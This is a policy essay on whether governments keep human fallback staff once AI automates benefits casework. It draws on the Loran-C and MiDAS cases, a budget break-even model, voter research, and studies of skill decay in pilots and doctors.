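Loran has therefore gone through two of the three possible outcomes. The government abolished a working system in 2010, and since 2018 it has had the equivalent of a paper fallback, a backup that exists in federal law but cannot provide the time.

A House subcommittee returned to the subject on 4 June 2026, and its witnesses agreed that GPS needed a complement but disagreed about what it should be (Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT*). One company wanted to send time signals from television towers, which it was already doing in three cities. Another wanted the communications regulator to change the rules for a radio band so that it could build a system on mobile phone networks, and a public-interest group objected that this would give the company spectrum worth billions of dollars. Several firms were launching their own satellites. The hearing did not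 resolve these disagreements. In October an assistant secretary of defense mentioned "ground-based GPS" for domestic military bases but gave no details, and in December RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) still called for a national system.

The best explanation for the delay, also from the hearing, is that GPS has not had a system-wide outage since it became fully operational in 1995, so no such failure has pushed the government to fund a national backup since Loran closed. The Federal Aviation Administration puts GPS availability at 99.9999 percent. Local disruptions are more common. In 2022 a jammer of unknown origin closed a runway at Dallas–Fort Worth airport and disrupted the surrounding airspace for nearly two days. Commercial flights worldwide reported more than 55,000 cases of GPS interference in 2025.

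### Three backups that consisted of people

Loran was mostly equipment, but the US Navy also had a human backup to GPS, since its officers could find their position by measuring the height of stars with a sextant. A good navigator could do this to within a few miles, while GPS was accurate to within metres and required no calculation by the navigator. In 1998 the Naval Academy announced that it would drop its celestial navigation course, one of its most demanding. It resumed teaching the subject in the 2015–16 academic year because the Navy was worried about attacks on GPS.

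Restoring the lessons took seventeen years but was fairly easy once the Navy wanted it. Navigation by the stars still worked, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because its students needed it for their licensing exam. The new lessons covered much less than the old course, though, and only practice without GPS would show whether a midshipman who has learned the principles can guide a ship across an ocean. RNTF's answers on Loran quote a 2018 military journal article, which found that controllers of recent exercises quickly restored space services they had cut off, so that units could meet their training objectives. An AI-off drill would be equally uninformative if the organisers turned the AI back on whenever staff fell behind.

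Weather observers kept more of their work. In the early 1990s the National Weather Service, with the Federal Aviation Administration and the Defense Department, began installing automated stations at airports to modernise the service and free its staff from taking routine readings. The machines reported around the clock at a consistent standard, but the cloud sensor looked straight up, so it could miss a storm approaching from one side. Within a few years, pilots and air traffic controllers complained. The agencies then set different levels of service for different airports. Observers at busier airports added what the instruments missed and took over readings when they failed, while many smaller airports had instruments alone.

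This case is only partly comparable because automated stations were better than observers at some measurements and worse at others, so observers still had useful work every day. If the stations had outperformed them at everything, the busier airports might not have kept their observers either.

Michigan's unemployment agency is the only case here that involves decisions about citizens. When it introduced the MiDAS system in October 2013, it laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, because it expected automation to do their work. A later audit of the system's fraud accusations showed that it was not better than the staff. The agency had let experienced staff go before anyone had compared the system's decisions with theirs.

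The agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement in 2015, after about two years. Claimants had to sue to secure a lasting commitment to human review, and the agency had to re-examine tens of thousands of old cases with a smaller workforce than it had before the trouble began. Michigan is a partial success because human review did return, but the audit had also found so many errors in cases people had reviewed that restoring human review was not enough to produce good decisions.

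| Backup | Who made the cut | Reason given | Time until regret or restoration | Did restoration work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loran-C | White House and Homeland Security | Obsolete beside GPS; $36 million saved in 2010 | Congress halted dismantling after almost 5 years | No; no national backup after nearly 17 years |
| Celestial navigation | US Naval Academy | GPS was easier and more accurate | Teaching resumed after 17 years | Teaching did, at a basic level |
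| Weather observers | Weather Service and partner agencies | Modernisation; freeing staff from routine work | Complaints within a few years | Yes, at busier airports |
| Human fraud decisions in Michigan | State unemployment agency | Automation would need fewer staff | About 2 years | Partly; review returned after lawsuits |

### The backups that nobody missed

These cases are easy to find because somebody regretted the cut. Campaigners have kept drawing attention to Loran for sixteen years, and in October 2026 three retired senior officials were still blaming budget claims made in the 2000s (RNTF, *Decades-old budget lies still harming National Security*, 2026). Hardly anyone writes about a backup that a government closed and never needed again, so the well-known cases make abandoning a backup look more dangerous than it usually is.

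Omega, a worldwide radio navigation system accurate to about a mile and a half, is one backup whose closure has been forgotten. Goward, who had relied on it as a Coast Guard helicopter pilot, thinks closing it was probably not a mistake, because Loran-C was still available in many places. Retiring a backup is much safer when another remains, but whoever retires the last one can still cite the earlier closures that did no harm.

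Even the Loran cut may have been less of a mistake than it appears. *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, a RAND study for Homeland Security by Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, estimated what realistic threats to GPS would cost. The estimates allowed for people adapting, such as by plotting a course by hand or delaying work, and for the alternatives that many users already had. The study found the costs "surprisingly low" and concluded that government investment in a general GPS backup appeared unwarranted.

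CISA's report to Congress cites a 2019 study for the Commerce Department and Homeland Security that put the cost of a thirty-day loss of GPS at about $1 billion a day. At that rate, one day without GPS would cost as much as running Loran for 27 years. But Loran would have prevented only part of the loss, because it could help only those who had bought receivers. CISA therefore recommended that users be responsible for getting through short outages.

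The RAND study is more favorable to Loran than its headline suggests. According to GPS World, it found that a backup for timing alone, possibly using eLoran, was cost-effective or close to it. Mason and colleagues also described diverse, proven fallbacks as highly desirable and recommended maintaining them. Keeping a cheap existing system may therefore have made sense even if building an expensive new one did not. Similarly, a benefits agency would find it easier to keep fifty caseworkers than to recruit and train fifty new ones after the last had left.

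A fair test would have to choose cases before knowing how they ended. A researcher could start with the volume that contained the Loran cut, gather similar lists from many years, pick out every proposal to close a backup, and find out whether it was closed and whether anyone later needed it. The same volume proposed cutting a second engine for the Joint Strike Fighter, a new military aircraft. This engine was a new design rather than an older method, but the administration made the familiar argument that development of the main engine was going well, so the Pentagon no longer needed a hedge against its failure. Congress had rejected the same cut every year since the 2007 budget. The second engine had received $465 million in 2009, about thirteen times as much as Loran, and a programme of that size gives contractors and their employees a good reason to lobby. The Pentagon cancelled the engine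 in 2011.

Lists of cuts would still leave out the backups that nobody tried to close, including those that kept working. A better study would start with an inventory, such as every navigation aid that the US government ran in 1995, when GPS became fully operational, and follow each one for twenty years. It would record whether the government abolished the aid, let it decay or kept it working, and whether the main system ever failed badly enough for someone to need the backup. It would count a backup as working only if it had passed a test or worked in a real emergency, since some backups may exist only on paper. The four cases show how a government comes to drop a backup, but estimating how often this happens, and how often it is a mistake, would require such a sample.

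### How far navigation resembles casework

Loran's budget history should apply fairly well to AI. A benefits agency's AI would probably also have a good record and cost less per task than the old method, and officials could again argue that the old method had few remaining users and that the government could build something better later. Restoring a human backup, however, would be quite different in practice from restoring Loran.

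Loran was easier to bring back than a staff of caseworkers would be. An empty station keeps its site and perhaps its antenna, and Faga thought that four stations could supply time to the whole continental United States. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers would need people who can interpret medical evidence and who know the current rules, which may have changed many times since anyone last applied them without AI. Celestial navigation is closer to casework because it depends on trained people, but its rules stay the same for centuries, and another academy was still teaching them.

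A casework fallback would have two advantages over a navigation backup. CISA stressed that a new navigation signal would not help users who did not adopt it, and most had little reason to pay for one while GPS was free. Claimants would not need to buy anything. One director could also maintain the whole casework fallback, whereas responsibility for Loran ended up spread across the government.

Navigation failures are also easier to notice than wrong benefit decisions. When a jammer blocks GPS, receivers lose the signal and pilots report it, usually within minutes. A faked GPS signal can mislead a navigator for longer, but a coastline or a depth sounder may still reveal the error. A wrongly refused benefit claim looks like a correct refusal until someone examines the file. In Michigan the false accusations accumulated for about two years, during which an official who looked only at the number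 of cases processed could have thought the system was working. A benefits agency may therefore cut its fallback after a year that seemed free of problems, even though the AI was failing throughout.

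## Why would a fallback that is never used lose in the budget?

An agency could cut its fallback after the AI had worked for years, on the advice of a budget office that used a sensible method and made no errors.

### The budget office's reckoning

The method compares the yearly cost of a fallback with the loss it would prevent on average. The office keeps the fallback if

p × (loss without the fallback − loss with it) > yearly cost of the fallback

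where p is the chance that the AI fails seriously in a given year. The part in brackets is what the fallback would save in such a failure. Dividing the yearly cost by this saving gives the break-even probability, the yearly chance of failure at which the fallback just pays for itself.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the imaginary benefits agency keeps a standby team of 200, larger than the fifty caseworkers considered so far, at $120,000 a person, or $24 million a year. A serious AI failure would cost the agency and the public $900 million without the team and $500 million with it, so the team would save $400 million. The team breaks even if the chance of such a failure is 24 divided by 400, or 6 percent, a year.

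The budget office first puts the chance of a serious failure at 10 percent a year, and it lowers this estimate after every year without one. After n such years, the estimate is 1/(10 + n), as if the office had started with a record of one failure in ten years and added each year since to that record.

| Quiet years so far | Estimated chance of failure | Expected saving, skill intact | Expected saving, skill falling |
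|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | $40.0 million | $40.0 million |
| 2 | 8.3% | $33.3 million | $27.0 million |
| 3 | 7.7% | $30.8 million | $22.4 million |
| 6 | 6.3% | $25.0 million | $13.3 million |
| 7 | 5.9% | $23.5 million | $11.3 million |

If the staff stay as good as they were, the team is still worth keeping after six quiet years, because its expected saving of $25 million exceeds its cost of $24 million. After the seventh, the expected saving falls to about $23.5 million and the office recommends disbanding the team. This recommendation isn't careless, because the office changed its estimate in response to evidence, counted the public's losses as well as the agency's, and kept the team for as long as it paid for itself.

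On the office's own assumptions, the agency was more likely than not from the beginning to disband the team without ever having used it. The chance of seven quiet years in a row is 9/10 × 10/11 × … × 15/16 = 9/16, or 56 percent.

The last column of the table adds skill decay, assuming that the team could save a tenth less with each year out of practice. The team then fails after the third quiet year instead of the seventh. Drills would slow the decay, but they cost money. If $3 million of drills a year kept everyone's skill intact, the team would cost $27 million and fail after the fifth quiet year. If the staff had lost so much skill that they could save only $100 million, the break-even probability would be 24 percent, and the team would fail even at the office's first estimate of 10 percent.

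The answer depends even more on how the office values harm to claimants, and it is hard to put a price on an eviction that follows a missed payment. If the office had used lower values and estimated that the team would save $200 million, the break-even probability would have been 12 percent and the agency would never have had a team. If it had estimated $2 billion, the team would have kept passing the office's test for 73 years without being needed.

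The formula also leaves out the cost of rebuilding the team. In the seventh year, the team costs less than half a million dollars more than it is expected to save, while recruiting and training 200 caseworkers again would cost many times that. If the supplier then replaced the AI with a new version that had no track record, the estimate might return to 10 percent, and the agency would want the team back. A careful office would allow for this and wait a few more years before dismissing the team. It would probably still do so eventually, since after twenty years without needing the team, the expected saving is $13.3 million, and keeping the team means losing more than $10 million a year on average.

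### Yearly budgets and other people's losses

Legislatures tend to fund staff one year at a time, so opponents of a standby team need to win only one budget round to cut it. A team with a 95 percent chance of surviving each round has a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty.

The yearly budget cycle also favours savings that arrive soon. If the agency disbands the team, it is certain to save $24 million next year. The $400 million cost may never arise, and if it does, the legislature may pay much of it through an emergency bill outside the ordinary budget. The officials who made the cut may have left their posts by then.

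Most of the loss would fall on people outside the agency. Suppose the agency would bear only $40 million of the $400 million, for overtime, repairs and corrected payments, while claimants, their landlords, hospitals, charities and local governments would bear the rest. If the agency counted only its own losses, the break-even probability would be 60 percent, and it would drop the team in the first year even if it agreed with all the office's other figures. Michigan's unemployment agency saved on pay in the same way, while claimants bore the cost of its false accusations.

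A central budget office should correct for this by counting everyone's losses. But it depends on agencies for most of its information, and an agency that wants to spend the $24 million on something else has little reason to collect evidence of what a failure would cost landlords and hospitals.

An agency may also lose its standby team without anyone deciding to disband it. Managers often cut staff by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. If 8 percent of the team left each year and the agency replaced none, 184 would remain after one year and 103 after eight. The first year's cut would save about $1.9 million. No one would lose a job, so the agency would make no redundancy payments and the press probably wouldn't cover the cut.

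Standby posts are especially easy to leave empty because a vacancy has no effect on the service in a quiet year. In a busy office, a vacancy causes a backlog within weeks, and the manager asks for a replacement.

The people who leave will often be the oldest, who decided claims before the agency had an AI. If the only three caseworkers who can assess a rare lung disease retire, the remaining 197 cannot decide those claims. A team at half strength may therefore save much less than half of what the full team would have saved, which makes the remaining half harder to justify. Attrition is also a plausible way to end up with a fallback that exists only on paper, because the team is still on the organisation chart and the continuity plan may still list 200 people.

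### Whether voters reward preparation

Politicians could overrule the budget office, and would have a motive to if voters rewarded them for being prepared. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do this, using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They matched results in about 3,100 counties with federal disaster spending in the three years before each vote, separating relief spending from preparedness spending. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting political loyalties would not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

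When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, it gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent on relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

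The $7 estimate of the damage prevented is rough, and given the paper's margin of error, the true figure could be less than $2 or as much as $13. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project in line might do less good. Still, preparedness would have been worth far more than its cost even if the true benefit was half the estimate.

The clearest pattern in the data is that voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on the vote. A standby team would do badly by this standard, because it pays no claimants in a quiet year. Politicians leaving office before the benefits arrive does not explain the result very well. Voters did not reward even projects the government started and finished within one presidential term,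 and they reacted to spending in the last year before an election much as they did to spending over three years.

A disaster can make people care about preparation for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The polls asked slightly different questions, and Congress had provided $3.6 billion for flood control in between, so some people may have thought the problem was being fixed. But interest clearly faded much faster than a budget office's estimate would fall. Under the rule in the example, one AI failure in the first seven years would keep the standby team above break-even until 24 years had passed.

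Voters may reward preparation when they can see it. In the late 1990s Project Impact, a programme run by the federal disaster agency FEMA, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, though other differences between the counties may explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage it had reportedly helped to limit. Malhotra later argued in Good Authority, a political science publication, that voters' failure to reward preparation helped explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic.

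Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value preparation. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 percent said the government should put preventing disasters first, while 20 percent chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

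People who favour prevention in a survey may still vote based on other issues, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. They found eleven general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which legislatures asked voters to approve measures solely for disaster prevention. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all general-election referendums proposed by legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. But voters in several states agreed to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests their support was sincere.

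The two studies are compatible, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted based on what they already knew, while Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had spent. News organisations cover floods and the relief that follows, but rarely levees that hold. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

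If this explanation is right, voters would probably support a standby team if asked, but hardly anyone will ask them. Far fewer people know how a benefits agency decides claims than know that rivers flood. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the project has support from both parties and is not wasteful, and if officials explain why people need it. A team of 200 people who have not decided a real claim in seven years could look wasteful.

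Even well-informed voters might punish a politician for spending more on prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. The voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention for the voters' own good, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more. They see the cost of prevention but not the disaster it averted, so they cannot easily tell a politician who is protecting the public from one who is wasting money or rewarding friends. A director who asks for $24 million to pay caseworkers whose work an AI already does might arouse the same suspicion.

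The model shows that governments could underspend on prevention even if voters are not foolish, but mistrust may not be the main reason they do. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. Most respondents who had little trust in government still wanted it to put prevention first.

### Duplication that makes government reliable

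Long before AI, people believed it was wasteful to keep a second way of doing the same work. The political scientist Martin Landau attacked this belief in 1969 in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opens with a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Many such overlaps make an airliner reliable, and Landau objected that administrators were trying to remove similar overlaps from government.

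His argument rests on how probabilities multiply. If an AI is unavailable one day in a hundred and its backup one day in ten, and the two fail independently, both are unavailable only one day in a thousand. Even a modest backup therefore means the service fails a tenth as often. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement that quotes Landau at length, contrasts this with a process that has no spare parts and needs all 100 of its steps to work. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time.

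Landau accepted that making a system almost perfectly safe could cost too much. His argument assumes that the backup and the main system fail independently, so it would not apply to a standby team whose only records are on the AI's servers. In the example, the first backup prevents nine failures in a thousand days, but a second identical one would prevent fewer than one more. Landau gives a good reason to have one independent fallback, but whether it is worth $24 million depends on what each failure costs.

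He also saw a use for duplication in quiet years. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with. The blog's earlier-cited post gives the example of rocket launches. The Pentagon was paying more than $400 million a launch on average, and did not learn that one could cost less than $100 million until SpaceX entered the market. Caseworkers who independently decided a sample of claims could likewise reveal that the AI was getting some of them wrong. The budget office's formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only what the caseworkers save once the AI has failed.

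Landau's view of efficiency became harsher over time, and in *The Arrogance of Optimism* he and Chisholm call it "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration". This goes too far, because an agency that pays for an unnecessary backup has less to spend on claimants. Duplication can also make people less careful. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work for treating what agencies do as fixed, when agencies that share a task may choose how much effort to put in. Officials overseeing the AI might check it less thoroughly if they knew a standby team could repair the damage.

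Jonathan Bendor tested Landau's idea on public transport in research that led to the book *Parallel Systems* (1985). His earlier study, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, compared cities that had organised their transport differently. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran buses and trains along overlapping routes. The bus agency had two long strikes, while the rail agency had mechanical breakdowns and labour disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, one kept running when the other stopped, and together they were more reliable than either alone.

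Washington, D.C., had a single agency for both trains and buses, and it did better than Bendor had expected, mainly because its engineers had chosen a cautious design for the railway. The agency also saved several million dollars a year by cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the trains. But senior managers thought their job was to finish the railway, and for several years they gave the old bus system too little money and attention. An agency that runs both an AI and its human fallback could easily neglect the fallback in the same way, because its director will probably owe her reputation to the AI, and the standby team will look like a remnant of the system she replaced.

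In 1989, an earthquake closed the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* describes how drivers took other bridges and many commuters switched to the railway tunnel under the bay, which had a lot of unused capacity. Before the earthquake, an efficiency expert might have called that capacity excessive.

Still, the railway carried paying passengers every day, and its managers and staff had their own reasons to defend it. The Bay Area had redundancy because two useful services happened to overlap, and such services are much easier to fund than one that exists only in case another fails. Bendor's findings are good evidence that duplication can make public services more reliable, but weaker evidence that a government would keep paying for a standby team.

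### Insurance that governments do fund for decades

Governments do pay for some protection that they hope never to use, so a fallback can sometimes keep its funding through years without use. The American nuclear arsenal is the most expensive example. The United States can launch nuclear weapons from land, submarines and aircraft, so that no single attack could destroy them all. A reader of Acquisition Talk points out that the Pentagon built this "triad" under the budgeting system that critics blame for removing duplication. The reader thinks the system's analysts understood that the Soviet threat required it.

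Long periods without use weaken the case for nuclear weapons much less than the case for a human fallback. Another country's missiles remain however long peace lasts, and intelligence agencies can count them, so the estimated danger need not fall. Supporters can also credit the weapons for the peace, whereas the AI gets the credit when a benefits agency has a year without serious problems. A nuclear attack would be so destructive that even a very small yearly chance of preventing one could justify a large budget. The armed forces and contractors also lobby for the money.

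Airport security owes its funding largely to being visible. Travellers pass through it on every trip, and most know what it is for. Healy and Malhotra mention it as an exception to their findings, because the United States invested heavily in protecting passenger jets after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They even suggest that voters may have pushed politicians into giving it too much attention. The standby team would be less visible, because few claimants would ever meet one of its members.

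Deposit insurance does not have to compete for money each year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which repays customers when an American bank fails, covers its running costs by charging banks premiums, so it does not need an annual vote in Congress. It also makes payments to individuals, the kind of government spending that voters rewarded in Healy and Malhotra's data. The banks that pay for it are also the ones whose failures it covers, so the costs and the losses fall closer together than they do at the benefits agency.

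A town's fire brigade competes for money every year, but its crews answer calls every week, so they stay in practice and residents see them at work. A standby team would have the same advantage if the AI broke down every few months, since each breakdown would give the caseworkers real claims to decide and the director something to show the budget office. If the AI failed only once in thirty years, the agency would probably have cut the team before the failure happened, even if the team would have saved enough in that one failure to cover its cost for all thirty years.

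## Could standby staff still do the work after years of AI operation?

The budget example assumed that a standby team would lose a tenth of its usefulness each year out of practice. Nobody knows the true rate for caseworkers, but it matters because an agency could pay 200 people for twenty years and then find that they could no longer decide a claim.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why standby staff might lose their skills. She was mainly concerned with operators who monitor an automatic industrial process and step in when it goes wrong. Designers leave these operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operators therefore need more skill than before, but they get less practice because the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of early automated plants had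 learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. A budget office would instead spend less on training, because it values the standby team less with each year that passes without a failure.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines a similar problem with an economic model. In the model, a firm can keep its workers involved in a task that AI does better, which lowers output now but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. Workers can build the most skill alongside an AI that usually works but sometimes fails, because they would have no reason to stay ready if it never failed.

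A caseworker has one advantage over a control room operator, because she can spend an hour with the rulebook while the operator may have only minutes. But she too would face the hardest cases with the least practice.

### What pilots forget

Autopilots and flight computers have done much of airline pilots' work for decades, so researchers have had time to study the effects. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

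*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found a similar split among pilots who had never stopped flying. The researchers put sixteen Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, still handled the aircraft fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the aids turned off.

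The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot land must climb away, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. When the researchers disabled the automatic warnings and fed the cockpit false airspeeds, fifteen of the sixteen followed the false readings until the stall warning went off.

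Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so the experiment shows what the pilots found difficult but not how much skill they had lost. The result is still a bad sign for a benefits agency, because casework consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that gave the pilots trouble, such as keeping track of a procedure and noticing that a record must be wrong.

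### Doctors who got worse, and doctors who did not

A standard measure of colonoscopy quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this share before and after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors used it in only some examinations. In the three months before its introduction, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. All nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

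That is a large drop for such experienced doctors in so short a time, and other things had changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case lost skill accounts for only part of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

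*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and detection of the more dangerous advanced adenomas did not fall significantly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI. After they stopped using it, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

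Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill might have been temporary, because researchers measured it while the doctors were still using AI on other patients. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegians, who may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline and the strongest doctors improved. Some of the study's researchers had helped develop the AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

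The medical evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that experts quickly lose skill when they work with AI. But all these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, often without AI, whereas caseworkers on standby would have stopped deciding claims.

### An office that switched off its software

A closer comparison is a firm whose accountants used software to track clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied what happened after managers discontinued the software, which had seemed to work well. According to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not complete the task without it, which caused clients serious problems.

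The researchers learned of the case when someone at the company mentioned it in passing (Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*). *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) reports that reliance on automation had made both the staff and the organisation complacent. People paid less attention to what the software was doing, to keeping up their own competence and to checking the results. Neither the workers nor their managers necessarily noticed the loss of skill.

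This evidence comes from a single company, and the researchers could not test the accountants' skill before the software arrived. Poor work without a tool also does not prove that people have forgotten anything. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, distinguish losing a useful tool from a change in the person who used it. The distinction matters to the agency, though not to a claimant waiting for a payment, because the agency can keep a copy of an old calculation tool cheaply, while restoring a skill takes months of training.

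Researchers do not seem to have given benefits caseworkers a before-and-after test like the Polish one. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers could gradually hand over critical tasks to a capable AI assistant and lose the knowledge needed to do them. It argues by analogy with other knowledge workers and does not measure anyone's skill. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), researchers interviewed recruiters who used AI to evaluate job applicants. Some, especially junior ones, seemed afraid to do parts of the job without AI or felt unable to. Others had used AI to learn about unfamiliar technologies.

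### An equation for skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to turn findings like these into a forecast. Their equation for skill is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where

- H is people's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence;
- t is time, so dH/dt is the rate at which skill changes;
- D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI, from 0 to 1;
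- α is the rate of learning;
- β is the rate of forgetting;
- ε is a small number, usually 0.01, that allows people with no skill to begin learning.

The first half of the equation describes learning. People learn only from the share of the work they still do, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know little, because they have little to build on, and slowly again as they approach full competence. The second half describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

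If people delegate everything, D is 1 and the learning term drops out, leaving dH/dt = −βH. Skill then shrinks by the same proportion in each period, so H(t) = H₀e^(−βt), where H₀ is the initial skill. For airline pilots, Park and colleagues estimate β at 0.002 a month. At that rate, pilots who delegated everything would lose about 38 percent of their skill in twenty years (e^(−0.002 × 240) ≈ 0.62).

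In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own skill and when others around them delegate. Park and colleagues simulated a hundred people following these rules, with some randomness. With K below 0.80, people kept at least 80 percent of full skill. They kept 59 percent at 0.85 and only 16 percent at 0.90. The researchers therefore put the critical threshold, beyond which skill collapses, at about 0.85. They also claim that recovery would be extremely slow, and that doing 20 percent of tasks without AI would preserve 92 percent more skill than the simulation's baseline.

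Park and colleagues call the threshold of K = 0.85 a hypothesis. They measure K by dividing AI's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. The threshold comes from their simulation, and without the randomness, the equations have no such tipping point until K reaches 1, where the AI matches a fully competent person. If the threshold were real, it would be too late to stay below it, because GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

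The forgetting rates have a weak basis because the paper fits each one to a single data point, and an equation with an adjustable rate can always fit one point. The 38 percent for pilots matches the six out of sixteen who flew the wrong heading in the simulator. The model treats this share of pilots who failed one test item as the share of skill that every pilot had lost. It also assumes that the pilots had delegated everything for twenty years, but eleven of the sixteen said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off.

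For medicine, Park and colleagues estimate the rate of forgetting, β, at 0.02 a week. They treat the Polish doctors as if they had delegated everything to AI for twelve weeks, but the doctors did 47 percent of their examinations in the later period without it. At 0.02 a week, a doctor who delegated everything would lose 65 percent of her skill in a year, which seems far too much for someone with decades of experience.

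Much of the model's validation uses school mathematics. With internet access as a proxy for delegation, the model closely fits 102 average test scores from fifteen countries. But unlike caseworkers, who would be forgetting something they once did well, pupils are learning mathematics for the first time. Changes in curricula and the pandemic could also have lowered the scores, and Park and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data what caused the decline.

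The paper says that people with no skill would need about 2,000 units of time to get back to half of full skill, even if they stopped using AI altogether. This does not follow from its equation. Solving the equation with the paper's own values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. If a unit were a month, recovery would take less than eight years rather than 167. That would still be far too long to wait for benefits, but an agency could plan for it.

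In the simulation, doing 20 percent of the work without AI raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92 percent increase that still left people with less than a third of full competence. They had to do 40 percent of the work themselves to keep more than half their skill.

None of this refutes the idea that people get worse at a task when they stop doing it. In another model, from *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), lost skill puts people at a disadvantage when they stop using AI, and the disadvantage grows the longer they have used it. An agency would therefore find it easier to go back to human decisions in the second year than in the twentieth, though it couldn't work out how much easier from either model.

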